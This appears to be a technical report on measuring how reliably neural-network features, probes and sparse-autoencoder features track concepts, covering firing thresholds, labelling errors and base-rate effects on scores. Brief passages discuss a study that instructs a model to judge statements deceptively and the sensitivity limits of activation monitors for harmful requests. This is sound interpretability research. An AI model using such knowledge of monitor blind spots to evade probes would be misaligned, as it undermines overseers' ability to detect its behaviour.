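# How reliably internal features of neural networks track concepts, and how to measure it

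## What it means for a feature to track a concept

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. These numbers result from training, and no engineer decides what each one stands for. Researchers often assign a meaning to one of them, reporting that it detects Arabic script, the fronts of cars, or false statements. In its simplest form, this is a claim that the number tracks a concept, meaning that it is high when the concept is present in the input and low when it is absent. One can check the claim by counting how often the number is high when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the number is high.

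*Position* (2025), a paper on using neural networks to find unknown concepts, defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. Under this definition, every input either has the concept or doesn't, which makes counting easier but simplifies many concepts.

### Neurons, directions, probes and dictionaries

The simplest candidate for a detector is a neuron, a single entry in a layer's list of activations. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. Neurons often make poor detectors. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic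 citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

A weighted sum of neurons may detect a concept that no single neuron detects. The list of weights is a direction in the space of activations, and the weighted sum is the projection of an activation onto that direction. Suppose a layer has only three neurons and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An Arabic sentence produces the activations (2, −1, 3), so its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. An English sentence produces (1, 4, 0.5), so its projection is 1.0. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector fires only on the Arabic sentence. The arithmetic is the same in real layers, which have hundreds or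 thousands of neurons.

One way to find a direction is to train a probe. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one for the concept, records the network's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights are the direction. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that probing is limited to concepts the researcher has named in advance.

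A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is the amount of that direction to add for a given input. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes each *f* as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions in those amounts, plus *b*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of *f*, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. The number of entries in the dictionary is its width. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian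 and Hu, 2025) examines SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model that have between 65,000 and a million entries, of which some 20 to 200 are active at once.

A dictionary entry has no label, so researchers commonly show a language model the passages on which the entry fires most strongly and ask for a short description, such as "legal clauses". That description is a hypothesis. Tian and colleagues note that a failed test of it could mean either that the description is inaccurate or that the SAE has learned a flawed detector.

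The differences between these objects hardly matter for testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats any single number determined by a network's input as a unit that can be scored, whether it comes from a neuron, a direction or an SAE. The rest of this report uses "feature" for all of them.

### The feature as a detector

Once there is a rule for when the feature fires and a label for each input, every input falls into one of four cells.

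| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | *a* (hit) | *b* (false alarm) |
| Feature does not fire | *c* (miss) | *d* (correct silence) |

Three rates come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is *a* / (*a* + *c*), the probability that the feature fires, given that the concept is present.
- Precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the probability that the concept is present, given that the feature fires.
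- The false-positive rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the probability that the feature fires, given that the concept is absent.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six photographs, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so it is a perfect detector of pets. As a detector of dogs, it has a sensitivity of 1 because it fires on both dogs, but the cat lowers its precision to 2/3 and raises its false-positive rate to 1/4. As a detector of animals, it has a precision of 1 but a sensitivity of only 1/2. A description that is too narrow therefore lowers precision and one that is too broad lowers sensitivity, so anyone who measures only one of the two will miss one kind of error.

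Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on the concept, while the false-positive rate is the share of tokens without the concept on which the feature fires. For rare concepts, the two can give very different impressions of how common false alarms are. Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature for Arabic script in their small model. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which it fired, so nearly one firing in five was a false alarm. But only 0.13% of all tokens were Arabic, so the feature fired on at most about 3 in every 10,000 non-Arabic tokens.

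Papers use different names for these rates, which makes their results easy to confuse. Bricken and colleagues call precision "specificity", which in medical statistics means one minus the false-positive rate. Oikarinen and colleagues call precision "recall", which elsewhere means sensitivity, and they call sensitivity "precision". Their usage is correct because they score the description as a predictor of the neuron, so the neuron's firing is the truth and the presence of the concept is the guess. The two names switch if the feature is the guess and the concept is the truth. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists further measures under names such as "purity" and "responsiveness". The only safe way to compare rates across papers is to check what each one is conditioned on, which is whatever follows the word "given" in its definition.

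### What a score belongs to

A reliability score applies to the combination of a feature, a firing rule, a source of labels and an evaluation distribution (the population of inputs from which the test examples come). The Arabic feature's precision of 81% is therefore not a property of the feature alone, and it could change if the firing rule, labels or distribution changed.

The 81% figure depends on the firing rule, which counts every activation above zero. Only 25% of tokens were Arabic among the feature's weakest activations, compared with 98% among activations above 5. A researcher who sets the threshold at 5 can therefore report near-perfect precision, but the feature will miss more Arabic tokens.

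A feature's measured reliability depends as much on the labels. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using an automatic score based on strings of the letters A, T, C and G to label text as DNA. The score missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps, and the feature fired on some of them, so these correct detections count as false alarms under those labels. The unit of counting also matters. A single Arabic character often takes up two tokens, and the Arabic feature typically fires only on the last of them, which is a miss if one counts tokens and a success if one counts characters.

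Which concept a neuron appears to track depends on the inputs. If we remove the bear, the monkey and the flamingo from the six photographs, "animal" and "pet" both describe the neuron perfectly on the remaining three, so we can't tell from those which concept it tracks. Oikarinen and colleagues recall a similar problem in earlier work on the language model BERT, where neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset seemed to do something quite different on another. Belinkov makes the dependence explicit by writing a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train and test the probe.

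### Tracking a concept and using it

These counts measure tracking, which is a correlation between a feature and a concept across inputs. They don't show whether anything later in the network depends on the feature. Testing for that causal role requires changing the feature's value, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. The Arabic feature passed this test when Bricken and colleagues set it to zero and the model assigned lower probability to the Arabic tokens that came next. They ran the test because an SAE learns from activations alone and could in principle pick up patterns in the data that the network doesn't use.

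Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why activity along a direction can follow a concept without affecting the network's output, and the reverse. The matrix that carries a layer's neuron activations onward sends some directions to zero, so activity along these "disconnected" directions can follow a concept perfectly and have no effect. Pushing the activations along a "dormant" direction changes the output, but in ordinary operation the activation along it is the same whether or not the concept is present.

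A poorly chosen intervention can make a network appear to use a direction to represent a concept when it doesn't. Suppose one neuron tracks the concept but has no effect downstream, while a second neuron can affect the output but is always 0 in normal operation. An input with the concept gives activations (1, 0), and an input without it gives (0, 0). If we copy the first input's value along the diagonal direction, which weights both neurons equally, into the second input, the second input's activations become (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron is no longer 0, so the output changes and the diagonal appears to represent the concept. Without the intervention, though, these neurons pass no information about the concept to later layers.

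Trained models also contain features that play one of the two roles but not the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took SAE features from two Gemma 2 models and listed the tokens that each feature's direction promotes as the model's next word. An input score measured how often the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly appear on that list, and an output score measured how much boosting the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. Few features scored high on both. One that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and boosting it did nothing useful; at high strength the model repeated "school". Another had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced fluent sentences about hair. Its input score of 0 means only that it fires most strongly on tokens other than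 the ones it promotes, so it may well track contexts in which hair is about to come up.

The evidence on probes is more recent. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements deceptively and broke down the direction of a truth probe into SAE features. Deleting features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the answer flipped the model's judgment on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the difference. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in the small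 model Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting the components that fed only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while deleting those that fed only the output changed all of them and barely affected the probe's score. The split is probably this sharp partly because the method selected components by their estimated influence on the probe or the output.

A model can use a concept even when deleting one direction that encodes it has little effect. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction from the activations of small sequence models and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did as well as the original (0.988 compared with 0.987 in one case), because the same information also lay along other directions, where later layers could still use it. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their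 relative accuracy on the task, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size.

A network may also use a feature as information about something other than the concept it tracks. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, compares this to the brain, where cells in the primary visual cortex directly indicate patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects in the world.

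How much this matters depends on the feature's purpose. Explaining an answer by saying that the model registered a falsehood requires both that the feature track falsehood and that the model use the feature. Someone who only wants an alarm when a feature fires in a running model needs just tracking, provided it holds on the inputs the monitor will meet. An auditor who takes a silent feature as a sign that the concept is absent relies entirely on the feature's sensitivity, which can't be judged from a list of its strongest examples. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to stand for harmful requests. Even if it fires only on harmful requests, it may miss most of the ones users send, in which case studying it reveals how the model handles a particular subset of them.

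## Defining the concept, the firing rule and the labels

Before counting hits and misses, researchers have to define the concept, decide when the feature counts as firing, and choose who or what judges whether an input contains the concept. These choices can affect the result more than the feature itself does. With ordinary labelling errors, a perfect detector of a rare concept can have a measured sensitivity of only 32%.

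### Where the concept comes from

Early work took its concepts from a list, usually the categories of an existing labelled dataset. A list fixes the concept before anyone has looked at the feature, so nobody can change the definition to fit the results. Sometimes the concept has to be fixed in advance, as when someone building a monitor for harmful requests has to test for harmful requests. However, the list may not include the concept that the feature tracks. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for describing neurons in image classifiers. Methods that chose from the categories of Broden, a dataset of images labelled pixel by pixel, did rather poorly, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that neurons in later layers respond to.

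A written description can name any concept that can be put into words. But its wording depends on the prompt and on which language model writes it, and Feldhus and Kopf note that it is often too general. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Sentences that a language model wrote from this description did not activate the feature strongly. The same description scored well on ordinary text because it was close to the true concept.

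A low score on a test like this doesn't show whether the description or the feature is wrong. Suppose we collect 100 sentences about belts and the feature fires on 40. The feature might detect the idiom perfectly, if 40 of the sentences happen to use it, or it might detect belts in general and miss 60 of them. The measured sensitivity is 40% either way. Tian and colleagues argue that this matters less for a neuron, because a neuron is part of the network, so if the description doesn't fit, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation to something in the network, and training may have produced a bad one.

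One alternative to a written description is to define the concept by the feature's own activating examples. Tian and colleagues have a language model write more text like the examples. When they added automatic descriptions to the prompt, the new text activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and ask the judge to pick the one that doesn't. They did the task themselves on 56 SAE features and were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

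The puzzle shows that a feature's examples have something in common, but it doesn't identify what they share. Like any test that uses only passages on which the feature fires, it also doesn't measure sensitivity. A test without a description therefore can't replace testing a concept that someone needs to detect, and is more useful as a second test. If a feature fires reliably on new text modelled on its examples but fails on text that matches its description, the problem is more likely to be in the description than in the feature. The researcher can then rewrite the description and test it again on inputs not used in the rewriting.

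### When the feature counts as firing

An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on most tokens, so zero is an obvious threshold for firing. But the researcher has to choose a threshold for a direction, because its projection is rarely exactly zero.

Counting every nonzero activation includes weak ones, which may not mean the same thing as strong ones. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of their puzzle in which all five passages activated the feature, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and the intruder from the weakest. If strength made no difference to meaning, a judge could only guess and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Raising the threshold can therefore change which concept the feature appears to detect, as well as the number of false alarms.

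Another common rule counts a feature as firing on a fixed share of inputs, such as the 5% with its highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues use this rule in their framework for scoring neuron descriptions. It makes features with different activation scales comparable, but it also means that each feature fires on 5% of inputs, however rare its concept is. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, at most one firing in fifty can be correct.

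A researcher with labelled examples can choose the threshold that works best on them. *MAxBench* (2026) tries several thresholds for each SAE feature and keeps the best of nine results, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. The best of nine results is partly due to luck, so the final score should come from inputs that were not used to make the choice.

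The threshold also interacts with the unit of counting. Activations belong to tokens, while labels usually belong to whole passages, so a pooling rule has to turn many activations into one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) sets out the usual options:

- The last token's activation can reflect the whole passage, because each token in these models is processed with access to everything before it.
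- The mean gives every token equal weight, which dilutes a concept that appears in only a few.
- The maximum picks up a concept that appears anywhere, but a single stray activation can decide the result.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used a form of the last rule, counting a feature as firing on a 128-token passage if it was active on at least one token.

Under that rule, a small error rate per token can produce a large one per passage. Suppose a feature fires falsely on 0.1% of tokens and its errors are independent. The chance that it does not fire on any of 128 tokens without the concept is 0.999¹²⁸, or about 0.88, so the false-positive rate per passage is 12%. For a passage of 2,048 tokens it is 87%. To keep it at 1% for 128 tokens, the rate per token would have to fall below 0.008%. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the passage rate. If false firings come in runs of four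 tokens, the 12% drops to about 3%. The rule also raises sensitivity. A feature that fires on only 40% of the tokens that express a concept will, if its misses are independent, fire at least once on 99% of passages with ten such tokens.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured a rate close to this 40% on images, where the tokens are small patches. They set the threshold so that only 2% of patches from images without the concept exceeded it. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches showing the concept exceeded it, yet most images with the concept had at least one patch that did. The best thresholds for deciding whether an image or text contained a concept were higher still, and typically let through only the top 5 to 10% of activations on tokens showing the concept. The exception was SAE features, which gave similar results across thresholds,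 perhaps because SAE training already suppresses weak activations.

With thresholds tuned in this way, the maximum beat every other pooling rule in their main comparison. On a dataset of short texts labelled for emotion, for example, it reached an F1 score of 0.45, against 0.28 for the mean and 0.21 for the last token. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is the best score.) The result doesn't carry over to every direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for directions fitted on last-token activations, the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons. On truthfulness, its AUROC (the probability that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it) was up to 0.10 lower. A direction fitted at one position may not work at others, so it is safest to read a direction the way it was fitted.

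Long inputs make it harder to choose how to combine scores across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes using a weighted average across tokens, with learned weights, fired too often on long inputs, and tried using the maximum instead. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise, which averages the scores within each window of adjacent tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token but can miss a concept that appears on only one token.

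### Who or what judges the inputs

The easiest labels to produce come from a rule that a computer can apply, such as checking which alphabet a character belongs to. But few concepts of interest have a usable rule, and a rule's errors are systematic, so collecting more data doesn't average them out. For example, Bricken and colleagues' letter-matching score failed on DNA sequences that contained spaces and gaps.

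Human raters can handle most concepts, but they are expensive and make scattered mistakes. In a crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, nine paid raters labeled each of 300 images for unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", with an error rate of about 13%. That rate is high for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and each rater errs 13% of the time, independently and in both directions, Bayes' rule gives only a 6% probability that the concept is present after one rater says yes. The probability rises to 31% if two out of two raters say yes, and to 75% if three out of three do. A two-to-one majority leaves it at 6%, because the no cancels one of the yeses.

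The team combined the votes by Bayes' rule, starting from a cheap image model's estimate for each image, which gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings. They also had raters look mainly at images on which the neuron fired strongly and the image model rated the concept as likely to be present, then reweighted the results to correct for this selection bias. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720. However, some of the image model's errors can enter the labels, and paid raters without specialist knowledge remain poor judges of specialist concepts.

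Language models now commonly replace human raters, and they have trouble mostly with borderline cases. Puri and colleagues had models rate passages as not expressing a concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clear, but on only 45% of those it rated as partial. Puri and colleagues leave out the partial cases when they score a feature. This gives cleaner labels, but the score then describes the feature's behaviour on easy inputs and excludes more passages (24,766) than GPT-4o rated as clear (19,716).

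Even curated datasets can contain many wrong labels. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared its labels with a majority vote of several language models and judged 25% of them wrong, well above the 13% disagreement found in an earlier check. The vote is fallible too, but when the researchers read sentences that CoLA labelled grammatical and that an SAE feature and a simple probe had marked as ungrammatical, most were ungrammatical. On the sentences where the vote and CoLA disagreed, the single SAE feature matched the vote more often than probes trained on CoLA's labels did. Scoring against CoLA's labels would have counted the feature's correct answers on mislabelled sentences as errors.

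Finally, a language model can write the test inputs, with the prompt serving as the label. A passage written in answer to "write about belts" counts as positive, and the negatives are usually ordinary text. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of this ordinary text will also mention belts. Each time the feature correctly fires on such a mention, it is scored as a false alarm. Asking the model for text that is *not* about belts is also a problem, because the instruction puts belts in the model's context. The positives can be flawed too, if the model strays from the prompt or writes only the most typical examples. It is therefore sensible to measure sensitivity on generated text, and precision on natural text with separately made labels.

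### How labelling errors distort the score

When a concept is rare, a labeller's positive labels can be mostly wrong even if its error rates are low. If 1% of 10,000 passages contain the concept, a labeller with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag about 95 passages correctly and 198 incorrectly.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
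| Concept absent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 passages labelled positive, or 32%, contain the concept. A perfect feature fires on those 95 and not on the other 198, so its measured sensitivity is only 32%. Its measured precision is 95%, because 95 of the 100 passages it fires on are labelled positive. If half of all the passages contained the concept, 98% of those the same labeller marked positive would contain it, and the feature's measured sensitivity would rise to 98%. Label errors can distort other scores too. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% can get a Matthews correlation near zero when the labels contain errors and one class is very rare.

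If the labeller's error rates are known, it is tempting to correct for them with algebra. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas of this kind for medical tests, where the reference diagnosis may be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a similar correction to the share of items that a language model marks as positive:

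true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true share. But the error rates have to be estimated from a sample that humans have labelled. Among 500 passages without the concept, we would expect 10 false positives but could easily see 5 or 15, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 2% to below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make such corrections unstable, and that unrepresentative samples can bias them in ways its diagnostics would not detect.

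Cleaning up the positive set is usually more worthwhile. The easiest way is to use a stricter cut-off, which is why Anthropic kept only the passages that Claude rated 9 or higher for relevance on a scale from 0 to 10. If a stricter cut-off lowered the labeller's sensitivity to 70% and its false-positive rate to 0.1%, the positive set would hold 70 true cases and about 10 false ones, making it 88% correct. But the remaining passages would be the most blatant examples, and the feature may do worse on subtler ones.

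Human spot checks show how serious the labelling errors are. Someone who read 100 of the 293 labelled positives would estimate that roughly 32% are correct, give or take 9 points. In this example, one person could read all 293 and keep the 95 correct ones. Checking the labelled negatives is much less efficient, because a reader would go through about 1,900 of them for each missed positive.

A second labeller can do the same work more cheaply if it makes different mistakes. Suppose we keep only the passages that both labellers call positive. If the second has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, about 90 true cases and 4 false ones remain. If it instead repeats half of the first labeller's false positives, 99 false ones remain and only 48% of the set is correct. Two language models may well share mistakes. In Paulo and Belrose's puzzle, the scores of the four larger models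 correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, and with the human scores at 0.77 to 0.84. Some of that gap is probably because the humans did fewer puzzles.

The feature can also share the labeller's mistakes, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If the labeller marks every mention of the word "belt" as the idiom, and the feature fires on every mention, its measured sensitivity looks excellent even though some of those mentions are not the idiom. Only a labeller that doesn't make that mistake, such as a careful human reader, will expose it.

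## Choosing a score, and how base rates change it

With a firing rule and a set of labels, a researcher can count a feature's hits, misses and false alarms and compute a score from them. Many scores depend on the base rate, the share of inputs in the dataset that contain the concept. For example, the same feature's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, can drop from nearly 100% on one dataset to nearly 0% on another where the concept is much rarer.

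### From error rates to precision

Suppose a dataset has *N* inputs, and a share *p* of them contain the concept. A feature with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* will produce *N* × *p* × *s* hits and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* false alarms. Dividing the hits by all the firings gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The relationship is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Dividing the hits by the false alarms gives:

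odds after firing = odds before firing × (*s* / *f*)

The odds before firing are *p* / (1 − *p*). Statisticians call *s* / *f* the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means the feature fires ten times as often on inputs with the concept as on inputs without it.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 had a very high likelihood ratio, about 3,300. Arabic made up 0.13% of tokens, so the odds that a token was Arabic were about 0.0013 before the feature fired. The feature's precision was 81%, so the odds after it fired were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. The ratio is 4.3 divided by 0.0013, which we can calculate without knowing *s* or *f*. The same calculation gives about 260 for the feature's weakest activations and about 38,000 for activations above 5.

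The table below shows how precision would change with the share of Arabic if these ratios stayed the same. Bricken and colleagues measured the middle row, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Arabic as a share of tokens | All firings | Weakest firings | Firings above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.97% | 99.6% | 99.997% |
| 0.13% | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 3% | 0.3% | 27% |

When half the test set is Arabic, nearly all of the feature's activations, weak or strong, are on Arabic tokens, so a researcher would have no reason to think that weak activations are poorer evidence of Arabic than strong ones. But in a corpus with one Arabic token in 100,000, nearly three quarters of even the strong activations would be on tokens that aren't Arabic.

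Precision doesn't measure how much Arabic the feature misses. In a sample of random text, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. A third feature fires on the first token of two-token Arabic characters, which the main feature skips. The SAE has divided the script among several features, so when one feature misses some text, another may still detect it. Counting a token as Arabic when any of these features fires would raise sensitivity, but it would also include every feature's false alarms.

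### When the error rates change as well

The table assumes that the feature fires on the same share of Arabic tokens in every dataset, and likewise for other tokens. This is true, apart from sampling error, when a researcher draws Arabic and non-Arabic tokens at random from one corpus and changes only the proportions. It is often false across different corpora, because a corpus with less of a concept may also contain different examples of it.

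Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate where the disease is rarer, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). One likely reason is that patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

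A feature's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can also depend on the corpus. The DNA feature in Bricken and colleagues' model may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, so its sensitivity would be lower on a corpus where DNA appears only in short fragments. Their Hebrew feature fires weakly on other languages with non-Latin scripts, so it would raise more false alarms on multilingual text than on English text, even if both had the same share of Hebrew.

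Small changes of this kind matter most when the concept is rare. If the Arabic feature's false-positive rate doubled, its precision would fall from 81% to 68% at the original base rate, but only from 99.97% to 99.94% on a test set that is half Arabic. The formula is therefore reliable when only the proportions within one population change. For a new population, such as the traffic a monitor will see, it gives only a first guess until someone measures both rates there.

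### What the common scores measure

A feature that fires once, correctly, has perfect precision, and a feature that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity, so most other scores combine the two kinds of error in some way. With *a*, *b* and *c* again standing for hits, false alarms and misses, the common ones are:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which works out as 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).
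- Intersection over union (IoU) is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*). It takes the inputs on which the feature fires or the concept is present, and gives the share on which both are true. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank features in the same order.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation and the label rise and fall together. For each input, one multiplies the activation's distance from its mean by the label's distance from its mean. The correlation is the average of these products, divided by the two standard deviations.
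- AUROC, the chance that a random input with the concept outscores one without it, counts ties as half. It is also the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is an average of precision over all thresholds, weighted by how much sensitivity each lower threshold adds. A feature that fires at random scores about *p*.
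- Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

The table uses a made-up feature to show which of these scores depend on the base rate. The feature's activation is always 0 or 1, its sensitivity is 80%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The table also includes accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the feature and the label agree.

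| Score | Concept in 1% of inputs | Concept in 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| IoU | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.895 |

AUROC and the mean activation difference stay the same because they compare the two groups of inputs without regard to their sizes. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare concepts, since a feature that never fired would also score 0.99 in the first column.

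When the concept and the firings are both rare, the correlation for a feature that is simply on or off is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity, which here is √(0.45 × 0.80), or 0.60. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 between the Arabic feature's activation and their script rule, over 40 million tokens. An on/off feature with that correlation and a precision of 81% would have a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough guide, because the real feature's activations vary in strength, which also affects the correlation.

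A low correlation can have several causes. The Hebrew feature's correlation was only 0.55, perhaps partly because another feature fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to having labeled hexadecimal strings as base64, although a separate feature fires on those.

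### When dependence on the base rate helps

Machine-learning researchers have long disagreed about which kind of score suits rare concepts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that a low false-positive rate misleads people when positives are rare. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, a feature with a false-positive rate of 1% will produce at least about ten false alarms for every hit, yet it could still have an AUROC of 0.995.

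Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for each positive. AUROC stayed constant as the proportions changed, while AUPRC changed drastically. At the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, one classifier's precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, or dividing by it, didn't remove AUPRC's dependence on the base rate, because the base rate affects each classifier differently.

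Richardson and colleagues suggest that people who care mainly about the strongest activations measure the area under only the part of the curve with a low false-positive rate. Their example sets the limit at 10%, which is far too lenient for a concept as rare as Arabic script. A feature with a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of at most about 1% for that concept.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the difference in two formulas:

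AUROC = 1 − average of *f*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (*f* / firing rate)

To compute the averages, we set the threshold at the activation of each input that has the concept, one at a time. The firing rate, which is the share of all inputs above the threshold, is small when the threshold is high, so AUPRC gives extra weight to false alarms among the strongest activations, whereas AUROC treats all ranking mistakes equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how the score will be used, and that a concept's rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. For example, someone who will read only the hundred strongest activations has good reason to care most about mistakes among them.

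AUPRC can also favour the parts of a dataset where the concept is common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ranking most improved overall AUPRC. Most of the benefit went to the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. If harmful requests were more common in one language than another, tuning a feature by AUPRC could likewise worsen its ranking of requests in the language where harmful ones are rarer.

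A score that depends on the base rate is useful when the test set has the same base rate as the intended use, because it then reflects how often a firing will be right in practice. It is misleading for comparing results across datasets, or for comparing features when some of their concepts are rarer than others. The made-up feature has an F1 of 0.57 in one column and 0.88 in the other, although it distinguishes the two kinds of input equally well in both.

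### Opposite verdicts on the same neurons

An earlier dispute about image classifiers shows how much the scores can differ. Some researchers had reported neurons that act as "object detectors", and others doubted that such neurons exist. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several of the competing measures to the same neurons in AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier, using the 721,536 images that AlexNet had classified correctly.

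One neuron looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, which is a precision of 98%. But there were 1,241 Monarch images in the set, so at this threshold the neuron's sensitivity was only 5%, and 72 of the Monarchs didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also tried the lower threshold that maximised sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The difference reached 0.82, which sounds good, yet they reported that more than 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. (Their other figures imply slightly less than 99%.)

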